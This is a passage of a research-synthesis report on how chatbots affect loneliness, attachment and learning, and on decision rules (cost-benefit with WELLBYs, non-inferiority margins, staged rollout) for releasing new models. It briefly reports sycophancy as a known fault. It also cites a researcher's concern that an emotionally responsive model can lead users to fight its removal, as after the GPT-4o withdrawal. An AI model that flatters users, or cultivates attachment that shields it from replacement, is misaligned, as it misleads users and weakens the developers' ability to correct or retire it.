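Usage data can mislead because people choose how they use a chatbot. In OpenAI's data on ordinary ChatGPT users, Phang and colleagues found most emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. People who wanted an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice, so anyone who relied on the usage data alone might have concluded that the voice feature made conversations more emotional.

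### Attachment and addiction

Researchers also disagree about how to describe people's bonds with chatbots. A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that involvement falls along a wide spectrum.

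Another 2026 review, in *JMIR Mental Health*, reaches more alarming conclusions. It links emotional relationships with chatbots to "addiction-like attachment", worse psychiatric symptoms and self-harm, according to *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The two reviews can be reconciled, because a few people can come to serious harm even if most users' bonds with chatbots do not resemble an addiction. Reports of severe cases also do not show how common such cases are.

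The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why better measures are needed, as the sceptical review argues. The researchers looked for signs of dependence by identifying participants who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. About 23 per cent did, and the researchers estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a warm variant instead of a cold one. But they measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and people can feel sad when a good film ends without being dependent on films. The researchers also gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44 per cent did. Goodbyes were common even among people given the coldest variant, so many participants may have said goodbye out of politeness.

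If a new version of a chatbot leads people to neglect their friends or lose sleep, that is a reason against deploying it, and the company does not need to decide first whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction. Sadness at the end of a conversation, without harms like these, is a much weaker reason.

### What could bear on a release

The best-supported finding for a company is that people's immediate reactions to a chatbot are a poor guide to its effect on their lives. Studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used different models in different countries, both found that people preferred a warmer or more agreeable chatbot, even though it had no detectable benefit for their wellbeing weeks later. On this evidence, a company should not cite user ratings, or better mood straight after a chat, as proof that a new model is good for people.

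The evidence would not justify blocking a chatbot just because it is warmer or has a memory. It gives more reason to correct sycophancy before release. The sycophancy finding is a single exploratory result, which by itself is weak grounds for delaying a model, but OpenAI already treats sycophancy as a fault for other reasons, and a company can often reduce it without losing anything useful.

Zhao and colleagues' result is about AI assistants in general, so it doesn't justify delaying a particular model. It does give companies and governments a good reason to fund a larger deactivation experiment, preferably by a different team. Diyi Yang of Stanford is an author of Zhao and colleagues' trial, the sycophancy trial and both studies of Character.AI users, so these four studies are not fully independent.

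None of these studies compares a released model with its successor. Kirk and colleagues come closest, but they compared their own modified variants of a single model. Their results, and those of Ibrahim and colleagues, are best read as evidence about features that many models share. Such evidence may be more useful than a comparison of two particular versions, since Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are both now well behind the frontier. But published trials don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra leaves people more or less lonely than GPT-6 Astra did.

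A trial of two versions would also have to account for the effect of the change itself. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions grieve when an update alters the companion's personality. If a company moved half its users to a new model and they felt worse for a month, they might be missing the old model rather than being harmed by the new one. The company could check by running the same comparison among people who had never used either version. If only the existing users felt worse, a slower changeover or the option to keep the old personality for a while would probably help more than cancelling the release.

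## Experimental evidence on learning and skill

Researchers who study learning can set an exam to test directly whether people who practised with AI can do the work without it. Most trials of loneliness rely instead on people's own accounts of how they feel.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, the students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT; GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers; or, as a control, textbooks and other traditional materials. All the students then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*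 reports the results relative to the control group.

| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Students who had practised with GPT Base scored about a sixth lower on the exam than the control group. They could ask the chatbot for answers, so they solved more practice problems but did less of the work that would have taught them how. Students who used GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but they did no better than the control group on the exam despite doing far better during practice. Both chatbots used GPT-4, so the difference in their effects came from how the researchers had set them up.

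A milder version of the same pattern appeared in a university course on mathematical proof. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports that students with early access to an AI assistant scored 2.56 points higher on homework than students who had to wait for it. On a midterm without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, experiments do not usually find harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it in supervised sessions. Those who could use AI scored about 0.25 SD higher on a test of the topic, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They were more likely to break the rules of the first test, so the immediate gain may be overstated. But the average gain across 14 other studies was similar,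 at 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

The students with AI learned more but did not rate their knowledge any higher. A company therefore can't find out whether its chatbot teaches people by asking them.

### Three tutoring trials with different results

Three large randomised trials of AI tutors came out in 2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* reports a substantial gain in mathematics in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, found small gains in Tennessee from Khan Academy, a website for practising school subjects, combined with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. At the University of Maryland, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that grades fell in courses that offered an AI assistant.

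| Place | What teachers did | How much students used the AI | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Planned and led each lesson with it | About 15 hours in eight weeks | Mathematics test by an outside firm | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Supervised individual practice | Median student messaged it on a third of practice days | District's regular mathematics test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
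| Maryland | Chose course materials for it | About 15% of students ever used it | Course grades | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, Google randomly assigned 48 classes, with 1,763 students, to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons or to continue as usual. In the Gemini lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Students sought direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations, and about 2 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a solution outright.

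Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training can't explain the gain. The structured lessons and pair work might explain it, because the comparison classes kept their standard lessons. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

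Students who began with stronger mathematical ability gained more. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of initial ability, so a student one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below average about 0.06 SD. A tutor can therefore raise average performance while doing little for the students who most need help.

The Tennessee trial lasted two years and covered 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in their remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, much as GPT Tutor did. Almost every student tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were answers without any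 explanation, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

The AI may have contributed nothing to the gains in Tennessee. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD, similar to the effect in an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, which found 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classes that practised most efficiently. Most of the Tennessee schools also used other practice software in their control classes, which made the comparison tougher than in Sierra Leone. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasizes the estimated 0.14 SD gain from a full year of active participation. That figure is too high if students continued to benefit after leaving the remedial sessions.

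The Maryland result looks like the most alarming of the three, but it is the hardest to believe. The trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, points out that only about 15 per cent of students with access used the assistant at all, and about 40 per cent of those had just one session. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD. If that fall came entirely from the students who used the assistant, each of them would have lost

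0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

on average, which would take a typical student to the bottom 3 per cent of the class. A few questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to do that.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors did less themselves because they relied on it. Chance is another plausible explanation, because the researchers randomised instructors rather than students. If differences between instructors accounted for a tenth of the variation in grades, the usual correction for clustering would reduce the effective sample from 2,379 students to about 270, although matching instructors by course recovers some of the lost precision. Grades are also a weaker outcome than a common test, since some instructors may mark more strictly than others.

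The Maryland assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards the answer. About 74 per cent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent were for feedback on a student's own work. The trial is better evidence that most students ignore an assistant their course does not require them to use than that AI tutoring harms learning, for which it is weak evidence.

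Another university trial supports this reading. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that learning outcomes rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level when instructors built AI tools to address problems in their own courses, such as a lack of feedback outside class. In that trial, as in Sierra Leone, teachers decided in some detail what students would do with the AI.

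But a teacher's involvement does not guarantee a good result. FutureEd describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey, in which researchers gave AI to teachers. Students became less motivated, and those with weaker teachers scored lower on exams. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the GPT Base trial, thinks the teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. A study that followed only the AI's users would have missed the harm to students.

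### Programmers and doctors

Adults at work usually want to finish a task, and any learning is a by-product. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, that group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the programmers who had worked without the assistant. The group with AI had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

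The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, and people who ask for explanations may learn more anyway. The experiment was also small, and because it took place in a single session, it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library.

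Most evidence over longer periods comes from non-randomised studies. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests that prohibit AI. Perhaps people determined to win such contests use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising.

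The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment failed to gain a new skill. The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

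All 19 doctors were experienced, so if the software caused the decline, it quickly weakened well-established skills. But a before-and-after comparison, like a chart of national loneliness around a product launch, cannot separate the product's effect from other changes over the same period. Patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the season may have mattered, and according to the review, the researchers could not rule out such explanations. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for recorded differences, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded ones.

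Centres that had not yet received the software would have been a useful comparison. The study is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided detection rates, but it is too weak to establish how much skill they lost. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed the question with a prospective trial that includes doctors with different levels of experience.

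### When losing a skill is a harm

People could give up mental arithmetic with little loss because calculators are almost always accurate and available. If AI becomes as dependable at formatting bibliographies, a decline in people's ability to format them unaided is no reason to delay deploying a model.

The case is different when the AI makes mistakes and the person using it is supposed to catch them. Bastani and colleagues give this as a main reason why learning still matters. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in a share e of the reports it drafts, and the accountant who checks them catches a share c of those mistakes. The share of reports that go out with a mistake is

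e × (1 − c)

| | Drafts with a mistake (e) | Mistakes caught (c) | Reports sent out with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, accountant in practice | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| New model, accountant out of practice | 1% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Much better model, accountant out of practice | 0.5% | 40% | 0.3% |

The new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but more mistakes reach clients because the accountant has lost the habit of spotting them. With the much better model, the gain in accuracy makes up for the loss of skill. An assessor therefore needs to know both how often the AI is wrong and how many planted mistakes its users can still find.

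People who check an AI's answers can also add mistakes by overruling correct ones, and this may happen often on tasks where AI is already more accurate than most people. For those tasks, it would be odd to insist that everyone keep a skill only so that they can supervise the AI.

In some work, the AI depends on the person for skills other than checking its output. Colonoscopy software can highlight only what the camera shows, and the doctor steers the camera. A doctor who has begun to look less carefully may fail to show part of the bowel, and more accurate highlighting would not help.

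The person's own aims matter too. A student takes an algebra course to learn algebra, so a chatbot that leaves them with a finished worksheet and a lower exam score has failed them, even if they enjoyed using it. The accountant, though, may be glad never to draft another report. It would be paternalistic for a company to make its chatbot less helpful to adults to protect skills they no longer want.

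However, each person's choice may leave too few experts for everyone else. Society can manage if most people lose a skill, as long as enough people keep it, but those who become experts must first learn it as beginners. If junior programmers let AI do the tasks on which their seniors learned to find faults, fewer people may be able to review AI-written code in ten years. Each employer has little reason to prevent this, because it can hope to hire people another firm has trained. This is a better argument for apprenticeships and supervised exams than for withholding a model, since beginners could use the previous model in the same way.

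### The model, the product or the setting

A developer can change its model and the product built around it but has little control over what happens in a classroom. A poor result in a skills trial is a reason to delay a new model only if that model contributed to it.

There is little evidence so far that the choice of model has made much difference to learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that effects on learning did not vary significantly with the model's version or the platform. The comparison included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ greatly in ability. The finding is only suggestive, because the studies of each model also differed in their students, subjects and tests. Google's trial is also inconclusive on this question, because its students moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro partway through.

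The design of an AI tool has clearer effects. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model and were tested in the same school, but only GPT Base lowered exam scores. The effort needed to ask for help may also matter. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants improved by 1.95 points without AI, by 1.66 points when asking for AI help took more effort, and by 1.32 points when it took less. The evidence for that difference is weak, but it is consistent with the result in Turkey, where students who could easily get answers learned less.

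Restricting access to a chatbot can also lower students' scores, so holding back answers may not suit every chatbot. In the laboratory experiment reported in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave university students a GPT-4 tutor to prepare for an economics exam with money at stake. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than students who had to wait before they could use it. Students who want to pass an exam may use an open chatbot to understand the textbook, while bored teenagers may use it to finish a worksheet.

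Not all design changes work. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Another maths tutor, Goblins, can speak through a cartoon version of the student's teacher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of 6,000 students in Arizona used Goblins for at least two problems a week, and that they scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Nobody randomised its use, so the students who used it more may have scored higher because they were keener. In a randomised trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most promising results on a delayed test when AI help was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise, though these gains were only marginally significant.

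On present evidence, effects on skill depend mainly on the product's design and the setting. The model is still worth testing, because many students use a general chatbot with no tutoring mode, and how readily it gives them a finished answer depends partly on its training. To isolate the model's contribution, *StudentBench* (2026) built tutors from different AI models using the same two sets of instructions. It randomly assigned students to tutors without telling them which model they had, then compared how much the students improved on questions from the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school.

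A developer could do the same with its old and new models and add a supervised test a week later. With a good baseline test, about 1,150 students would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD. The trial would take weeks instead of months. If students learned less with the new model, the developer could keep the old one in its product for schools, or change how the new one responds to homework, while releasing the new model to everyone else.

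## Combining wellbeing evidence with safety tests in one decision

A new chatbot may make students better at algebra, leave some users lonelier and pass every safety test. Whether a company should release it can depend as much on the rule for combining these results as on the results themselves.

### Four decision rules

The simplest rule is to put all the evidence on a scorecard and let senior staff judge it. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official manual for appraising public spending and regulation, takes roughly this approach. Civil servants first discard any option that would not meet the government's objectives, then set out the costs, benefits, risks and effects on different groups in one table. They need not choose the option with the highest ratio of benefits to costs. A scorecard can include effects that nobody knows how to price. But two boards could read the same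 table and make opposite decisions, and a board that wants to release a product will usually find a row that supports release.

A cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money and adds up the results, counting users' consumer surplus as a benefit and any harm to their wellbeing as a cost. This makes the trade-offs explicit and gives full weight to a small effect on millions of people, which a board might otherwise dismiss. The drawback is that someone has to assign a monetary value to harms such as loneliness.

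A minimum standard is a level that each outcome must reach, so a large gain in productivity cannot make up for a loss of friendship. For example, a company might require that no more than 22 per cent of its users are lonely. Outsiders can easily check whether it meets this standard. But a chatbot is only one influence on loneliness. A companion app could fail because lonely people choose it, even if it helps them, and a harmful chatbot could pass because most of its users have busy social lives.

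A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by comparing the new model with the current one. Medical researchers use it to test whether a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the standard one. The company sets a margin in advance, which is the largest decline it will tolerate, say 0.05 points of life satisfaction. The new model passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect relative to the current model lies above −0.05.

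An imprecise study fails a non-inferiority test, whereas an ordinary significance test would let the company declare success because it found no significant decline. The main danger of a non-inferiority margin is that small declines can add up over many releases. The company can limit this by also comparing each release with the same older model.

### Why severe risks usually stay separate

Most designs require a model to satisfy severe-risk thresholds before anyone weighs its benefits. Similarly, the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* has analysts build a public project's essential features into every option rather than trade them off.

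The benefits of a popular chatbot are large and fairly certain, while nobody knows the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a release would bring users £1.2 billion of benefits but might help someone cause £1 trillion of damage. The benefits would exceed the expected damage only if the probability of that damage were below 0.12 per cent. No existing test can distinguish a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, so the company could justify either decision by choosing which estimate to use. The victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic may also never have used the chatbot, and its users' enjoyment would not compensate them.

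The case for weighing benefits and risks together is that a strict risk threshold also trades one against the other, but hides the trade-off. Suppose one model is slightly better at writing emails and falls just inside the threshold, while another would greatly speed up cancer research and falls just outside it. A strict rule releases the first and holds back the second, even though the second would do far more good for hardly any more risk. People can also die because a useful model is delayed. Economists have even tried to weigh human extinction against faster growth. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) note that in a model by Charles Jones, the right choice depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether extra consumption can keep adding to their wellbeing without limit.

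This argument is good for deciding where to set a threshold, but weaker for deciding whether to respect it. People who set a threshold in advance can take the benefits of AI into account before a finished product is waiting to launch. Once they have set it, a failed safety test should stop a release, however much users would enjoy the model. A company can still hold back a model that passes its safety tests if the model is bad for people.

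Safety fixes can also change the wellbeing results. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse more requests, a distressed user may find it colder. The company should therefore repeat its wellbeing tests after a safety fix.

### The price of a WELLBY

Including wellbeing in a cost-benefit analysis requires a monetary value for it. In 2021 the UK Treasury valued one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to the government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the lower figure is as consistent as possible with the value officials already used for a year of healthy life, and the upper figure comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

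The Treasury does not appear to have revised this value since. The 2026 Green Book refers readers to the separate wellbeing guidance for the value. When an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she pointed to the 2021 version and did not announce a new one (Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026)).

An analyst applies the price of £13,000 by multiplying it by the change in life satisfaction, the number of people and the number of years. If a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person per year, or £5,200 per person in total. If the effect lasts only six months, the benefit is £1,300 per person.

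The UK government advises analysts to do this only when they are highly confident about the effect. They should have less confidence in estimates for marginal changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, and "almost no confidence" in very small trials of fairly trivial interventions. A chatbot update is probably much closer to a few extra cinema trips than to having a job, which is worth about 0.46 points of life satisfaction on top of the income it brings.

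The valuation method also affects the result. The UK government valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property by applying its own WELLBY price to the effects of flooding on life satisfaction found in a study for Anglian Water, an English water company. Surveys that asked customers to put a price on avoiding floods gave £101,500. For sewage flooding outside the home, the two methods gave £16,375 and £7,200 respectively. Researchers estimate consumer surplus with questions more like those in the surveys, so weighing it against WELLBYs means comparing amounts reached by different methods.

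### A worked decision

The figures in this example are invented. A company with 100 million users tests a warmer version of its chatbot on 77,000 people, while another 77,000 keep the old version.

| Evidence | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 7.20 | 7.19 | −0.01 (−0.03 to +0.01) |
| Share of users who are lonely | 20.0% | 20.2% | +0.2 points (−0.2 to +0.6) |
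| Extra value to each user | – | £1 a month | – |
| Severe-risk tests | Passed | Passed | – |

If the fall in life satisfaction is real and lasts a year, the loss is 0.01 × 100 million = 1 million WELLBYs, worth £13 billion. The extra value to users is only £1.2 billion.

But the estimate is very uncertain. With a standard deviation of 2 points, its margin of error is

1.96 × 2 × √(2/77,000) ≈ 0.02 points

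which is worth £26 billion in either direction. A good baseline survey would reduce this to about £18 billion, which is still more than the estimated loss.

| Rule | What the company set in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Directors judge all the evidence | Could go either way |
| Cost-benefit sum | Release if benefits exceed costs | Do not release (net loss of £11.8 billion) |
| Minimum standards | Life satisfaction of at least 7.0, and no more than 22% lonely | Release |
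| Non-inferiority margins | Life satisfaction falls by less than 0.05, and loneliness rises by less than 1 point | Release |

The cost-benefit sum has the weakest basis, although it seems to give the clearest answer. Its net result could plausibly range from a loss of £37.8 billion to a gain of £14.2 billion.

Collecting more data would hardly help. Analysts who follow the Green Book calculate a switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption would reverse the decision. Each user values the new chatbot at £12 a year, and at £13,000 per WELLBY, a fall in life satisfaction of 0.0009 points would cancel that benefit. By the usual sample-size formula, the company would need about 75 million people in each of two groups to detect that fall reliably, but it has only 100 million users. For an ordinary update, the result of the WELLBY calculation will therefore depend mostly on chance.

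The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies with larger effects. In an illustration, the UK government compares two wellbeing programmes. One costs £2,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, or about £3,200 per WELLBY. The other costs £550 per person and raises it by 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY. A company could use the same method to compare two ways of helping isolated users, without putting a price on a WELLBY.

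The non-inferiority rule gives a firmer answer, but that answer depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.02 points instead of 0.05, the new chatbot would fail, because its true effect could plausibly be a fall of 0.03. For 100 million users over a year, a margin of 0.05 points means tolerating a loss worth up to £65 billion. A stricter margin requires a larger study. If the two chatbots were equally good, the company would need about 25,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 0.05, and about 160,000 with a margin of 0.02. A company that chooses a margin should state the monetary value of the largest loss it would tolerate, so that others can object.

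### Harm that an average hides

Among 100 million users, an average fall of 0.01 points could mean that every user lost 0.01 points. It could also mean that 1 million users lost a whole point each, about twice the effect of losing a job, while the rest were unaffected. Both cases give the same WELLBY total, although most people would find the second much worse.

One remedy is to give more weight to people who are badly off. The UK government already does this with income. In one of its examples, an extra £1 for someone in the poorest fifth of the population counts as £2.40. An assessor could similarly weight a loss of life satisfaction more heavily for people who were already unhappy, but there are no agreed weights for this.

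The company could also apply a separate non-inferiority margin to each group that might suffer most, such as teenagers, people who were already lonely and the heaviest users of the old chatbot. It should choose a few groups in advance. If it tested 20 groups for harm at the 5 per cent significance level, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent.

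Small groups also give imprecise results. If 2 per cent of the people in the example were heavy users, each chatbot would have 1,540 of them, and the margin of error for their life satisfaction would be 0.14 points. The study could easily detect a one-point loss but could not show that the loss was below 0.05. The company would have to recruit more heavy users or accept a margin wider than 0.05 for them.

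### Waiting, staging and reversing

A company that is unsure about a model can wait for more evidence, release it in stages, or release it and be ready to withdraw it. Economists disagree about which is best, partly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might find it impossible to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. An industry should adopt the technology when

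extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss from being stuck)

where μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate per year at which the harm would appear if so, and η is the probability that the industry could not switch back.

As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and adoption becomes safer. If μ starts at 20 per cent and harm would take 20 years on average to appear, μ is still about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster. In the researchers' numerical example, half of the industries that adopt would be stuck with the new technology, with damage worth one to five times their output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. Faster growth calls for more caution because the damage grows with the technology's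 power.

Firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the industries where it could do the most harm until it seems reasonably safe. A similar rule for a chatbot might let adults use it before schools do.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that their result depends on the assumption that society learns about harm simply by waiting. If society can discover harm only when people use the technology, it learns nothing about that harm by delaying use.

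Suppose a chatbot would bring £1 billion of benefits a year but has a 40 per cent chance of also doing £3 billion of damage a year. Releasing it for one year would lose £0.2 billion on average (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). But if the company would notice any damage by the end of the year and withdraw the chatbot, there is also a 60 per cent chance of £1 billion in benefits the next year. If £1 next year is worth 90p now, that adds £0.54 billion on average, so the release is worthwhile despite the first year's expected loss. If the company could not withdraw the chatbot, the release would lose money on average in both years.

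Gans also argues that laboratory tests work badly when harm depends on how people change their behaviour, which applies strongly to friendship and skill. But he assumes in his model that harm becomes easier to notice as more people adopt the technology, and is certain to be noticed once everyone has. That may be true of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, but not of a slight increase in loneliness, because once everyone has the new chatbot there is nobody left to compare them with. For such harms, the case for learning from use supports a randomised staged rollout rather than the fastest possible release.

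| Possible harm | Can tests reveal it before release? | Can the company undo it? | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Often | No | Wait until the model passes |
| Flattery | Often | Mostly, if it hosts the model | Test, then release in stages |
| Loneliness | Rarely | Partly | Randomised staged rollout |
| Loss of an established skill | No | Slowly, if at all | Follow small groups for years |

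Acemoglu and Lensman's figure of 40 to 60 years is for adoption across a whole economy, not for a single model, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers behind it. Their argument is most relevant to a company that publishes a model's weights, since it can't take them back.

### Withdrawal also has costs

Even a company that hosts its model cannot always reverse a release without distressing users, because some become attached to the model. Boles reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13 to 38 per cent. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20 to 33 per cent. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become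 someone else. Among posts expressing such loss, about 20 per cent in the Replika forum and 15 per cent in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

The pattern extends beyond these two updates. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Immediately after these disruptions, Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress and grief and used more suicide-related language. However, Reddit users are more devoted than most users, and a despairing post is not enough to diagnose the person who wrote it.

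A rough calculation shows how much weight to give users' grief when a chatbot is withdrawn. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users may be heavily attached to ChatGPT, which would be 150,000 people in the invented example. If each lost half a point of life satisfaction for two months after a withdrawal, the total would be 12,500 WELLBYs, or about £160 million. This is far less than the £13 billion loss if the new chatbot lowers everyone's life satisfaction by 0.01 points for a year. Grief will therefore seldom be a good reason to keep a harmful model, although a suicidal user needs help whatever the total.

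Attachment also makes it harder to withdraw a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers after users protested its removal. The paper cites a researcher who regards such attachment as a safety concern in itself, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. This is a strong reason to look for harm in the first weeks of a staged rollout, when fewer people have become attached.

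A company can also make a withdrawal gentler. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which people felt less loss when researchers warned them that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. Warning alone is not enough, as OpenAI's advance announcement of GPT-5 showed. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect rules protecting vulnerable users to cause more such endings, and found that no platform had deliberately designed how a relationship with a companion should end.

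### Is it paternalistic?

Holding back a chatbot because it might make adults lonelier is paternalistic, since it limits their choices for their own good. Many people make friends, take jobs and move to cities without asking a company's permission, knowing that they may end up less happy.

The Replika case shows how such a restriction can be too broad. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the update also removed the feature for adult subscribers in other countries. An age check would have matched the problem more closely.

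People seem to resent having a change forced on them, separately from losing the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined protests against the removal of GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, posts that described the change as forced were more likely to demand rights and autonomy but no more likely to express grief. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a kinder farewell would not satisfy people who object to having no choice.

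Leaving everything to the user isn't neutral either, because the company already decides how warm the chatbot is and what it remembers, and changes both without asking. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that users usually have no record of what an update changed and no way to decline it. A company that adjusts a chatbot's personality to increase use has little reason to object in principle to adjusting it for users' benefit.

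Letting users choose also does little to protect people who would like to use a product less but can't, and it doesn't protect the friends a user neglects. When the likely harm is modest and falls on adult users, the company should tell them about it and offer a setting, such as a less agreeable personality. A restriction is easier to justify when the users are children, the harm is severe or other people bear it.

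### Return on Flourishing and the Human Impact Scorecard

Two proposals try to turn these considerations into a procedure. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a measure called Return on Flourishing,

RoF = ΔF / C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the cost of the resources used. Flourishing is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. A company should normally approve or expand an AI system only if:

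1. its return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise;
2. no important part of flourishing falls below an agreed threshold;
3. no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss;
4. the result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and assumptions;
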